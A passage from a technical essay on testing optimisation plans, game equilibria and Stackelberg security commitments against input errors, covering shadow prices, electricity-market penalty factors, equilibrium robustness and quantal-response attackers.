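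Shadow prices also give a quick estimate for errors in coefficients. If an activity uses δ more of a resource per unit than the formulation specifies, a plan with x units of it needs δx more of the resource, which has roughly the same effect as lowering the limit by δx. In the first program, if each hour used 2.02 budget units instead of 2, 50 hours would need one extra budget unit, which would worsen the optimal value by about 0.01. In the second program, if each hour took 1.02 staff-hours instead of 1, the plan would need one extra staff-hour, which would worsen the optimal value by about 0.99. Solving the second program again with the new coefficient gives a loss of 0.95.

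All these figures assume that the agency learns the true numbers in time to replan. If it has already committed to (50, 50), either error leaves it one unit short. The loss is then whatever it takes to find that unit, which can be large even if the limit's shadow price is low.

### Running the test

An analyst with an interval for each input can test the constraints in four steps:

1. List the constraints that the plan meets exactly or almost exactly, and mark those that contain estimated numbers.
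2. Calculate the magnification factor of each marked constraint and multiply it by the plausible relative error.
3. Keep the plan fixed, draw many sets of numbers from the intervals, and record how often and how far the plan breaks each constraint. Repeat this with errors that share a cause.
4. Solve again for each set, and record the best value and any set for which no feasible plan exists.

The third step matters most when the plan has to be final before anyone knows the true numbers, and the fourth when there will be time to revise it. Suppose the agency turns out to have 95 staff-hours and 140 budget units. The fixed plan needs 5 more hours and 10 more budget units than that. If the agency can replan, it can switch to (45, 50), which is worth 95.45, about 5 percent less than it expected.

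The fourth step can also reveal sudden infeasibility, where a small change leaves no feasible plan. Suppose the agency has promised each program at least 50 hours. The computer still returns (50, 50), worth 100.5, and may still report a shadow price of 0.99 for a staff-hour. But if the agency loses one staff-hour, it can't keep both promises. To see how close a plan is to this point, the analyst can have the solver minimize the staff-hours needed to satisfy all the other constraints. The minimum is 100 with promises of 50 hours, which leaves no margin, and 80 with promises of 40 hours.

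Sometimes a problem is sensitive to small errors only because of how somebody wrote its constraints. If a formulation requires x + y = 100 in hours and also 60x + 60y = 6,000 in minutes, the second equation is redundant, but entering 6,001 by mistake leaves the problem with no solution. In *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Numbers for Linear Optimization*, Ordóñez and Freund classed 72 percent of the NETLIB problems as ill-conditioned. In the extreme case, this means an arbitrarily small change in the data can make a problem unsolvable. After automatic pre-processing, which can remove redundant constraints, the figure was 19 percent. Simplifying a formulation is therefore worthwhile before concluding that the real decision is fragile.

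### Hard limits and preferences

The NETLIB test treats every constraint as a hard limit, which the plan must never break. Many constraints in real formulations are preferences entered as limits. The agency can't use staff it doesn't have, but its director might well approve 151 budget units. An analyst can identify the hard limits by asking what would happen if the plan exceeded each binding constraint by 1 percent. An answer like "the tank overflows" indicates a hard limit, while "we'd pay some overtime" indicates a soft one, and the overtime rate is the number to enter.

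A soft limit goes into the objective as a penalty. For the budget, the agency could subtract k for each unit overspent, maximizing 1.01x + y − ks subject to 2x + y ≤ 150 + s, where s is the amount overspent. If k is 0.02, the optimal plan stays within the budget. If k is 0.005, it overspends by 50 units and puts all 100 hours into the first program, for a net gain of only 0.25. The optimal plan changes at k = 0.01, the shadow price of the budget. In a linear program, a penalty keeps the plan within the limit only if it is at least as high as the shadow price.

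A penalty that is large enough can therefore become too small when another input changes. If the benefit of the first program rises from 1.01 to 1.05, the shadow price of the budget rises to 0.05, and a penalty of 0.02 no longer prevents overspending.

### Penalties in electricity markets

Electricity markets depend on such penalties because a dispatch engine has to produce an answer every few minutes, even when the limits conflict. AEMO's *Dispatch information* calls a failure to solve "unacceptable". In the market that covers eastern and southern Australia, the engine is a linear program that can break almost any limit at a price. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) sets the price as a multiple of the market price cap, the most that a megawatt-hour can cost. That cap was 20,300 Australian dollars in 2025/26, according to AER's *Electricity prices above $5,000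 MWh* (2025), from the Australian Energy Regulator. Combining the two gives these penalties:

| What the engine would violate | Factor | Penalty per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero output from a unit that is out of service | 1,160 | A$23.5 million |
| Network limits that protect equipment after a failure | 360 | A$7.3 million |
| Meeting customers' demand | 150 | A$3.0 million |
| Secure limits on the heating of power lines | 30 | A$609,000 |
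| Sharing output evenly between equally priced offers | 0.000001 | 2 cents |

AEMO chooses these sums to put the limits in order of priority and doesn't present them as estimates of damage. It usually sets them above the price cap so that the engine uses every available generator, however expensive, before breaking a limit. The factors change from time to time. For example, *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reproduces a notice that added a factor of 3 for a constraint on minimum system load.

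Keeping the order is difficult because penalties add up. A generating unit can offer five services that raise the grid's frequency after a disturbance, and the requirements for these services have factors of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, which total 37. AEMO set the factor for cutting off customers at 150 so that the engine would forgo all five services from four units (4 × 37 = 148) before cutting off customers. For violations of equal size, a fifth unit would bring the total to 185, and cutting off customers would then carry the smaller penalty.

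AEMO also pairs some hard limits with soft ones. Before a planned outage, the engine must reduce the flow on part of the network. A soft limit sets a fast reduction, with a penalty based on the forecast shadow price of the outage limit, so the engine can reduce the flow more slowly instead of causing a price spike. A hard limit with a factor of 26 requires a slower reduction that finishes on time regardless of prices.

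The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, caps the shadow price of each network limit, and the engine allows the limit to be exceeded when the shadow price reaches the cap. In ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025), the caps for overloads that a single equipment failure would cause range from $2,800 to $4,500 per megawatt, depending on the line's voltage. If shifting output between two generators relieves a line by only 2 percent of the amount shifted, relieving 1 megawatt takes a shift of 50 megawatts. With a cap of $2,800, the engine will make that shift only if the generators' prices differ by no more than $56 per megawatt-hour. Replacing a generator priced at $0 with one priced at $2,000 would require a cap of $100,000. But if the line stayed overloaded, that cap could add $50,000 per megawatt-hour to the price at some locations.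 ERCOT accepts that the engine will sometimes leave a line overloaded, and its operators then take other steps, such as switching lines or starting more generators.

Even specialists get penalties wrong. In Western Australia, AEMO urgently revised them three times in five weeks in late 2025. It made the first revision on 30 October to stop the engine from breaking safety limits, and the second six days later to stop it from switching off facilities that should have kept running at their minimum level. The third, on 4 December, adjusted the penalties for those facilities again and reversed four of the six changes made in October. AEMO's *AEPC_2026_07 Dispatch Algorithm Formulation* (2026) proposed writing the results into the formal procedure from 2 December 2026.

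These penalties often apply. AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025) counts 9,127 broken constraints in Western Australia from April to June 2025, with at least one in 30 percent of dispatch intervals. Nearly all were limits on how fast a facility could increase its output, and 201 were network limits. A planner whose model has penalties can look for penalties in the wrong order before the error affects a real plan by tightening the limits until they conflict, solving the model, and showing the people responsible which limit the solution breaks.

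## Testing an equilibrium against errors in the payoffs

In a game, every player has an objective, so an error in one player's payoffs can change what all of them do. A bound like the one for plans still applies, but it limits how much a player could gain by deviating, not how much the players earn.

### A bound on the gain from deviating

Let v be a player's supplied payoff for each combination of moves and u the true payoff, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The same limit holds for mixed strategies, because an expected payoff is a weighted average of cells, so its error is a weighted average of their errors. Take an equilibrium s of the supplied game, and let s′ be the same set of strategies with one player's strategy replaced by any other. For that player,

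u(s′) ≤ v(s′) + ε ≤ v(s) + ε ≤ u(s) + 2ε.

The argument is the same as for plans, except that the middle step now holds because s is an equilibrium of the supplied game. In the true game, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating alone, so s is a 2ε-equilibrium. If the solver returns only a δ-equilibrium, the bound becomes 2ε + δ.

Suppose each of the firm's payoffs in the inspection game is wrong by 0.1 in the direction that favours cheating. The firm then gets 1.1 from undetected cheating, −3.9 from detected cheating and −0.1 from complying. If the inspector audits one time in five, the firm averages 0.10 from cheating and −0.10 from complying. A firm that cheats one time in four could gain 0.15 by always cheating, which is within the bound of 0.2.

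*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves the result in both directions for games whose payoffs come from a noisy simulator. Every equilibrium of the true game is also a 2ε-equilibrium of the supplied game, so listing all the 2ε-equilibria of the supplied game misses none of the true equilibria. The list will also include some strategy profiles that aren't equilibria of the true game, but each of them is still a 4ε-equilibrium of it.

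The bound uses the largest error in the payoff table, which tends to be larger in bigger tables. If the payoffs have independent, normally distributed errors, the largest of the 8 errors in a two-by-two game is typically 1.7 standard deviations. In a ten-by-ten game, with 200 payoffs, it is typically 2.9. Some errors don't change the equilibrium, however. For example, if an audit costs the firm 5 in staff time whether or not it has cheated, leaving out that cost raises both of its payoffs under an audit by 5.

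### How a small error removes an equilibrium

Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 2.99. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to defecting would lose 0.01. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. But if a lone defector really earns 3.01, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each earns 1.

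The 2ε bound still holds, since the error is 0.02 and a player who keeps cooperating with a cooperator gives up only 0.01. But if both players defect to gain that 0.01, each ends up 2 worse off, which is 100 times the error. This can't happen with a plan, because nothing responds to the planner's choice.

| Lone defector's payoff | Equilibria | How sure of the other's cooperation a player must be to cooperate |
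|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | both cooperate, both defect, or both mix | 67% |
| 2.99 | both cooperate, both defect, or both mix | 99% |
| 3.01 | both defect | cooperating never pays |

In the mixed equilibria, each player cooperates with the probability in the last column. That column also shows that cooperation was already fragile at 2.99, since a player who sees a 2 percent chance that the other will defect does better by defecting.

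More accurate payoffs don't remove the problem. If a lone defector earns 3.001, mutual cooperation is a 0.001-equilibrium, yet it is as far as possible from the only exact equilibrium. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) makes the general point that, however small the tolerance, some approximate equilibria are far from every exact one. This also matters for solvers, because finding an ε-equilibrium isn't necessarily a step toward finding an exact one, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns.

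An analyst can still answer some questions about a game safely from slightly wrong payoffs. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) shows that small errors in the payoffs cause only small errors in the players' welfare at a given set of strategies and in the most that a player could gain by deviating. An analyst can therefore estimate what everyone would earn by cooperating. Estimates of what they would earn in the best or worst equilibrium are much less certain, because a small error in the payoffs can add or remove equilibria.

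### Mixed strategies depend on the other player's payoffs

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between actions. Suppose one player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Left is better for Column by a if Row plays Top, and Right is better by b if Row plays Bottom. For Column to be indifferent, Row must play Top with a probability p such that pa = (1 − p)b, which gives

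p = b/(a + b).

If a and b are both 0.02, Row plays Top with probability 0.5. If they are really 0.03 and 0.01, the probability is 0.25. An error of 0.005 in each of Column's four payoffs is enough to cause this change, and for payoffs around 100, that is an error of only 0.005 percent.

With payoff errors of up to ε, the probability can move by as much as 2ε/(a + b), as long as 2ε is smaller than both a and b. Larger errors can eliminate the mixed equilibrium by making one action better for Column whatever Row does. In the inspection game, the firm's two differences are 4 and 1, so if its payoffs are off by up to 0.25, the right audit rate could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent.

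Row's own payoffs don't appear in the formula. If undetected cheating does damage of 8 instead of 4, the inspector's equilibrium audit rate is still 20 percent, while the firm's cheating rate falls from 25 to 12.5 percent. Testing the audit rate therefore requires varying the firm's payoffs, since varying the damage would show no sensitivity.

But people do respond to their own payoffs. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt (2001) in which Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row earns 8 for Top against Left, 2 for Bottom against Right, and 1 otherwise. Column earns 1 in the first two cases and 2 otherwise. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time regardless of the payoff for Top against Left, but 96 percent of the people playing Row chose Top. A Column player who expected this could always choose Right and average 1.96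 instead of the equilibrium 1.50.

Foster gave a game with the same proportions to six language models. When they reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. Some calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly but still chose a single action. By contrast, professional tennis players and soccer penalty takers come closer to the equilibrium mix in studies Foster cites. For inexperienced players, then, a mixed equilibrium is a poor forecast, and an error in their own payoffs can matter a great deal.

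Even someone who only wants to follow a computed mixed strategy should draw the actions with a random number generator. When Foster told the models which probabilities to use, the frequencies of their choices differed from those probabilities by an average of 15 to 19 percentage points. When the models used a random number tool, the difference was 1 to 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

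### Whether the computed equilibria cover the true ones

An analyst who has found every equilibrium of the supplied game may want to know whether the true game could have an equilibrium far from all of them. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) defines a condition for this in two-player games. A game is (ε, Δ)-stable if, after any change of at most ε in each payoff, every equilibrium of the changed game is within Δ of some equilibrium of the original. The distance between two strategies is the probability a player must move between actions to turn one into the other, so lowering the probability of one of two actions from 0.5 to 0.25 is a distance of 0.25. The distance between two pairs of strategies is the larger of the two players' distances. Every game is stable with Δ = 1, so the condition is useful only when Δ is small.

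There are too many possible changes to the payoffs to check each one, but Balcan and Braverman prove that this isn't necessary. They use a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, called *well-supported*, in which every action a player uses has an expected payoff within a given tolerance of the best available. An ordinary ε-equilibrium can include a very bad action if the player uses it rarely enough. A game is (ε, Δ)-stable exactly when every well-supported 2ε-equilibrium is within Δ of an exact equilibrium.

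One half of the proof resembles the 2ε argument. In an equilibrium of the changed game, players use only their best actions, and undoing the changes can make those actions at most 2ε worse than any other. The other half starts with a well-supported 2ε-equilibrium. Changing the payoff of each action in use by up to ε can make those actions equally good, and lowering the payoffs of the other actions by up to ε can ensure that none is better than the actions in use, so the equilibrium becomes exact. The analyst can therefore search one game for approximate equilibria instead of solving thousands of perturbed games.

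In one of their examples, each player can stay home for a payoff of 0.5 or go to one of several meeting places, which pays 1 if the other player is there and 0 otherwise. Their result implies that payoff errors of 0.01 can't produce an equilibrium more than 0.04 away from an original one.

An equilibrium can disappear even when the game is stable in this sense. The cooperation game with a payoff of 2.99 is stable for errors of up to 0.02, with Δ equal to 0.04. Every equilibrium that such errors can produce is close to mutual defection, mutual cooperation or the original mix. But the same errors can also remove the mutual cooperation equilibrium. The stability condition allows this because it applies only to the equilibria that remain.

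### Which equilibria survive small errors

Survival is easiest to check when each player has a single best action. Let m be the smallest amount that any player would lose by switching. If each payoff can be wrong by up to ε, the errors can reduce this loss by up to 2ε, so the equilibrium survives when ε is smaller than m/2. This limit is 0.005 for mutual cooperation at 2.99 and 0.5 for mutual defection.

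*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) proves a similar result for large populations, where such an equilibrium always tolerates some payoff error. The paper also tests equilibria against slight misjudgements of how many people choose each action. Mixed equilibria in which people want to do the opposite of others fail this test, because they depend on people being exactly indifferent between actions.

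*Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that Wu and Jiang called an equilibrium *essential* if every nearby game has an equilibrium near it, though not necessarily the same one. Mutual cooperation is essential at 2.99 but not at exactly 3, where it would still be an equilibrium but the slightest increase would remove it. The definition doesn't specify how near the games must be, so m still has to be computed even when an equilibrium is known to be essential.

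Most equilibria are essential. In the formula b/(a + b), for example, a small change in a or b moves the probability only a little as long as both are positive. In larger games, the probabilities solve a set of equations that make each player indifferent among the actions in use, and no unused action can be better. If the solution is isolated and moves smoothly with the payoffs, and every unused action is strictly worse, a small enough error shifts the probabilities slightly and leaves the same actions in use. This argument fails only when the payoffs contain an exact coincidence, such as a tie between a used and an unused action. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost never contain such a coincidence, which is why theorists say that "generic" equilibria persist.

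People don't choose payoffs at random. Someone who scores outcomes from 0 to 10 in whole numbers will produce many ties, and modellers like symmetrical formulas. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) gives an example in which Betty and Sue control the heating in adjoining rooms. In the model, Betty's best setting exactly equals whatever Sue chooses, and Sue's exactly equals whatever Betty chooses, so every shared setting is an equilibrium. If Betty's best setting is really 1.001 times Sue's, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0.

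When players choose from a continuous range, limiting the payoff errors isn't enough to keep an equilibrium exactly where it is. Lotidis and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can upset any equilibrium, because a tiny ripple in a payoff curve can reverse its slope at the equilibrium. The analyst also has to limit the error in the slope, which means asking how much an extra unit of price or effort would add to the payoff.

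Games with several steps contain ties that the person specifying the payoffs did not choose. Suppose a rival decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent decides whether it would respond with a price war. If the rival stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, a price war gives the rival −1 and the incumbent 0, and peace gives each of them 1. In one equilibrium, the rival enters and the incumbent keeps the peace. In a range of others, the rival stays out because the incumbent would fight with a probability of at least one half. Threatening to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff in these equilibria, since it never has to carry out the threat.

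The table for this game has two cells for "rival stays out", one for each of the incumbent's plans. Both cells describe the same outcome, so the incumbent earns 2 in each, and a real error in that value would change them together. If an analyst instead perturbs the cells separately, making them 2 and 2.01 with the higher figure for peace, then keeping the peace is better whatever the rival does, and every equilibrium in which the rival stays out disappears. Those equilibria would survive if both cells changed together, so payoff tests should perturb outcomes instead of cells.

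The threat is also suspect because the incumbent would rather keep the peace if the rival sometimes entered by mistake. Kohlberg and Mertens built such mistakes into their definition of *strategic stability*, which applies to sets of equilibria. Roughly, a set is stable if, for every pattern of sufficiently rare mistakes, the game has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller set has this property. The equilibrium with entry is stable in this sense, but the range of equilibria without entry is not. According to *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), Mertens later reformulated the definition. Some sets that are stable under the original definition contain no sequential equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which every player's plan makes sense at every point the game could reach.

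*Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) discusses a test of robustness to payoff errors that uses only the game at hand. Each connected set of equilibria has a whole number called its index. If the index isn't zero, the set survives small payoff errors in every equivalent way of writing the game. In the market example, the index is 1 for the equilibrium with entry and 0 for the others.

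### Doubt about what the other player knows

An equilibrium can also fail when every payoff is right, if the players aren't sure that they all know the payoffs. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the standard example, Ariel Rubinstein's email game. In a version with numbers filled in, two players each choose A or B. Conditions are normal six times in ten and special otherwise. Each player earns 1 if both choose A in normal conditions or both choose B in special ones. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 2, and every other payoff is 0.

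Only player 1 sees the conditions. If they are special, player 1's computer automatically emails player 2's computer, which sends a confirmation, and the computers keep confirming each other's messages until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, then chooses.

Assume that player 1 chooses A in normal conditions, where A is never worse than B. If player 2 receives no email, conditions are almost certainly normal, so player 2 chooses A. Suppose conditions are special and player 1 receives no confirmation. Either the email got lost, with probability 1 percent, or the confirmation did, with probability 0.99 percent. The email is slightly more likely to have been lost, so player 2 has probably chosen A. More than half the time, choosing B would then lose 2, and otherwise it would gain at most 1,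 so player 1 chooses A as well. The same reasoning applies to player 2 after one email, to player 1 after one confirmation, and so on for any number of messages.

The players therefore never choose B, even after fifty confirmations. If the special conditions were *common knowledge*, meaning that both players knew of them, knew that the other knew, and so on forever, choosing B together would be an equilibrium and give each player a payoff of 1. Few people would follow an argument through fifty steps, so the game poorly predicts what two colleagues would do after a few emails. But it shows that assuming almost everyone knows the payoffs can be very different from assuming the payoffs are common knowledge, as an ordinary payoff table does.

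Kajii and Morris (1997) asked which equilibria are safe from all doubts of this kind. They considered games in which the payoffs are very probably the ones in the table but might differ, and players can have any private information about them. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) calls these games ε-elaborations, where ε is a probability, not an error in a payoff. An equilibrium is robust if every such game with a small enough ε has an equilibrium that leads to nearly the same behaviour. The 2025 paper uses a weaker definition, which more equilibria can meet.

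For two players, Kajii and Morris found a simple sufficient condition. Each player has a minimum level of confidence that the other will play the equilibrium action, above which playing their own equilibrium action is the best choice. If the two minimums add up to less than 100 percent, the equilibrium is robust. They add up to 2 percent for mutual defection at 2.99, which meets the condition, and 198 percent for mutual cooperation, which does not. In the special conditions of the email game, the minimum for each player is 33 percent for A and 67 percent for B, which fits the way the argument ends in A.

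The distance between two descriptions of the players' knowledge is therefore harder to measure than the distance between two payoff tables. Researchers had proposed two measures under which close descriptions lead to similar approximate equilibrium payoffs, and Kambhampati (2025) proved in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* that the two measures agree. The people running a game can often remove the doubt by announcing the payoffs to all the players together, so that everyone sees everyone else hear them.

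### Running the test

If a language model wrote the payoffs, someone should check them against the written description before testing the equilibrium. If one side commits to a strategy before the other moves, the analyst needs the separate test for committed strategies. Otherwise, an analyst with an interval for each payoff can test the equilibrium as follows.

1. Find the equilibria of the supplied game. For each one with a single best action per player, calculate m, and for each mixed one, calculate the payoff differences behind its probabilities.
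2. Draw many sets of payoffs from the intervals, changing each outcome as a whole and moving payoffs with a common cause together.
3. Find all the equilibria of each perturbed game. If the game is too large for that, run the solver from many starting points.
4. Match the equilibria in both directions. Look for original equilibria that have no counterpart nearby, and for new equilibria that resemble none of the originals.
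5. Record the changes in the strategies and in each player's payoff, the most that anyone could gain by deviating from the original equilibrium, and which equilibrium the solver returns.

If every payoff in the cooperation game has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium in only 28 percent of draws when a lone defector's supplied payoff is 2.99, but in more than 99.9 percent when it is 2.50. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in practically all draws.

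Matching in only one direction can hide a serious problem. *Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) studies players who each receive a separately garbled copy of the payoffs and take it to be exact. One of its examples is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go to the same place but have different favourites. If they go together, the player whose favourite it is earns 3 and the other earns 2. If they go separately, both earn 0. The game has three equilibria: both go to the first place, both go to the second, or each goes to their own favourite 60 percent of the time.

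If the noise is tiny, each player's copy of the game still has three equilibrium strategies, almost identical to the originals. A test of whether every original equilibrium has a counterpart therefore passes. But the players choose separately, so nine pairs of strategies are possible, and six of them match no original equilibrium. For example, if each player picks the equilibrium at their own favourite place, both earn 0.

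With larger noise, the original equilibria get lost too. When the noise in each payoff has a standard deviation of 1, Varsos and colleagues calculate a 3.5 percent chance that all three equilibria keep a counterpart within 0.1. Their calculation gives different figures for the two players, although the players' positions in the game are equivalent. Recalculating from the same assumptions gives about 11 percent. By either figure, the full set of original equilibria is unlikely to survive errors of that size.

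The mismatched pairs arise because the game has more than one equilibrium and the payoff table doesn't determine which one each player uses. Two people who run different solvers on the same error-free table could also end up with a mismatched pair. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

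The equilibrium a solver returns often depends on how it searches. Suppose a solver starts both players of the cooperation game at a 50 percent chance of cooperating and improves their strategies step by step. If a lone defector's payoff is 2.99, cooperating at that starting point yields an average of 1.50 and defecting yields about 2.00, so the solver moves to mutual defection. It would reach mutual cooperation only if both players started out cooperating more than 99 percent of the time.

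Some solvers can't return certain equilibria. Lotidis and colleagues note that almost all learning methods rule out the mixed equilibrium in games with two pure equilibria and a mixed one. They also prove that, with random noise in the feedback, a popular family of these methods has no chance of settling on an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability. The inspection game has only this kind of equilibrium, so the last audit rate such a solver reached would not be a reliable choice.

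A solver may also return an equilibrium that is robust but worse than others available. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members all receive the same payoff. In its example, two identical taxis serve one group going home and another going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. If the solver has to give both taxis the same strategy, its best option is to have each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that such a solution is an equilibrium and that this result is robust to errors in the payoff. The taxis take different groups in the two better equilibria, but neither taxi can reach one by changing its strategy alone.

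The analyst can separate the solver's influence from that of the payoffs by solving again with the same payoffs but a different starting point and order of actions. If the answer changes, better payoff estimates won't settle which equilibrium to use, and the people who will rely on the answer have to decide which one they want and how the players will coordinate on it.

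## Testing a committed strategy against errors about the opponent

In the games so far, the players chose at the same time, but in a security patrol one side usually goes first. An airport's police settle on a pattern of checkpoints, and an attacker can watch it for weeks before choosing a target. Game theorists call the police the leader and the attacker the follower. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to the strategy that gives it the best result after the follower sees it and responds. That strategy is usually mixed, so the attacker learns how often the police guard each terminal but not where they will be tomorrow.

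*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems built on this model. ARMOR schedules road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns air marshals to flights. The defender has to know the attacker's payoffs to predict the response. The attacker only has to see the patrols, which the model assumes will happen. That assumption often matters less than one might expect, because Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if a patrol may always cover fewer targets than its schedule allows, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The result fails if the attacker can hit several targets at once.

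In the audit game, the inspector does better by committing first. In the Nash equilibrium, the inspector audits 20 percent of the time and has an average payoff of −1. If the inspector publicly commits to auditing 21 percent of the time, cheating is worth −0.05 to the firm, so the firm complies and the inspector's average payoff rises to −0.21. Lowering the rate toward 20 percent keeps improving this payoff, so no rate above 20 percent is best. At exactly 20 percent, the firm is indifferent, and the inspector's average payoff is −0.20 if the firm complies but −3.40 if it always cheats.

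Most solvers return the 20 percent because they compute a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that an indifferent follower chooses the response the leader prefers. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that this assumption makes the optimum well defined, and that the leader can generally make that response the follower's only best one with a small change in strategy.

### Why the optimum sits on a tie

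Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. The attacker gains 5 from attacking an unguarded target and nothing from attacking a guarded one. The defender loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 2 if an attack on B succeeds.

| Time spent guarding A | Attacker's average gain at A | Attacker's average gain at B | Target attacked | Defender's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.00 | 2.00 | A | 6.00 |
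| 49% | 2.55 | 2.45 | A | 5.10 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 | either | 1.00 or 5.00 |
| 51% | 2.45 | 2.55 | B | 1.02 |
| 60% | 2.00 | 3.00 | B | 1.20 |

When more than 50 percent of the time is spent at A, the attacker chooses B, so extra time at A only makes the attack more likely to succeed. The solver therefore cuts the time at A until the attacker is about to switch, and computes a cost of 1. If the attacker really values A at 5.01, an attack there is worth 2.505, so the attacker chooses A and the cost is 5. The best commitment would have cost about 1, so an input error of 0.01 causes a loss of 4. The bound for plans, which limits the loss to twice the error, doesn't apply because the error is in the attacker's objective rather than the defender's.

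The defender's own figures matter much less. The answer is 50 percent as long as a successful attack does the defender more harm at A than at B, because these figures only determine which side of the tie is safe.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that the example is typical. For almost all payoffs, the leader has a single best commitment. It is either one fixed action, to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixed strategy, to which the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. Among the commitments that produce a given response, the leader's best is at a corner of the set, as in a linear program, and a corner that mixes actions lies where two responses tie. Zero-sum games are an exception, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

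### Moving off the tie

The obvious fix is to guard A slightly more often than the computed strategy does. At 51 percent, the defender's expected loss is 1.02, and the attack stays at B unless the attacker values A at more than about 5.2. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) applies the same idea to a follower who has to estimate the commitment from observations. For that follower, a margin of 1 percentage point is too small. An attacker who watches 100 patrols has a 38 percent chance of seeing the guard at A fewer than 50 times if the true rate is 51 percent, but only a 2 percent chance if it is 60 percent.

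In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) treat all such errors together by letting the follower choose, for whatever reason, any response less than δ worse than the best one. The leader then chooses a strategy assuming the follower will pick the response that harms the leader most. If each of the follower's payoffs can be wrong by up to ε, a δ slightly above 2ε is enough to cover the errors, by the same argument as for Nash equilibria.

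Their bound on the leader's loss from this protection depends on Δ, which measures how strongly the leader can steer the follower. For every response, the leader must have some commitment that makes that response better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most δ/Δ, provided δ is smaller than Δ. The proof mixes the computed commitment with a little of the one that steers most strongly toward the wanted response. In the example, always guarding A makes B better for the attacker by 5. For a margin of 0.1, the mixture is 98 percent the original commitment and 2 percent "always guard A", so the leader guards A with probability 51 percent. The leader loses 0.02, compared with the 0.2 that the bound allows.

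The mixture is easy to compute, but the best protected commitment is hard to find. Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game. The running time of their exact method may double with each additional follower action, so it suits games with a handful of targets.

Sometimes no small shift in the commitment can make the assumed response strictly best. An air marshal flies a tour that covers several flights, for example, so cutting the protection of one flight may mean cutting it for others. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and one guard. The standard solution gives the defender −1/3 if the attacker picks the second target. But every small change to the patrols makes some other target more attractive, and the best result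 the defender can guarantee with such a change is close to −2/3. A quite different set of patrols guarantees almost −1/2. An analyst can check for this problem with a linear program that finds the largest margin, across all feasible commitments, by which the follower prefers the assumed response to every alternative. If that margin is zero, no commitment can make the response strictly best, and the analyst shouldn't count on the computed value.

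### Attackers who choose imprecisely

A margin keeps an attacker who always picks the best target away from A. A less careful attacker may choose A anyway. *Quantal response* models describe such an attacker with probabilities. In the common logit version, the probability of attacking target j is

e^(λUⱼ) / (sum of e^(λUₖ) over all targets k),

where Uⱼ is the attacker's average gain at j. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target.

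Under this formula, equally attractive targets are equally likely at every λ. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, use this to calculate how much the standard solution promises in excess of what it delivers. As λ grows, the targets outside the tie drop out, and the overstatement approaches

the defender's best payoff among the tied targets − the average payoff over all of them.

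For A and B, the payoffs are −5 and −1. The solver reports −1, the average is −3, and the overstatement is 2.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on the placement of decoys in computer networks. The defender chooses how often to put a decoy on each node, and the attacker picks a node. They built four games from two networks, with 8 and 16 nodes, and two versions of a standard scale for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities. In each game, they computed the best commitment for each of six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested it against attackers with each of the same six values. The commitment did better than the standard solution in all 144 cases, even when the assumed λ was wrong by a factor of 100.

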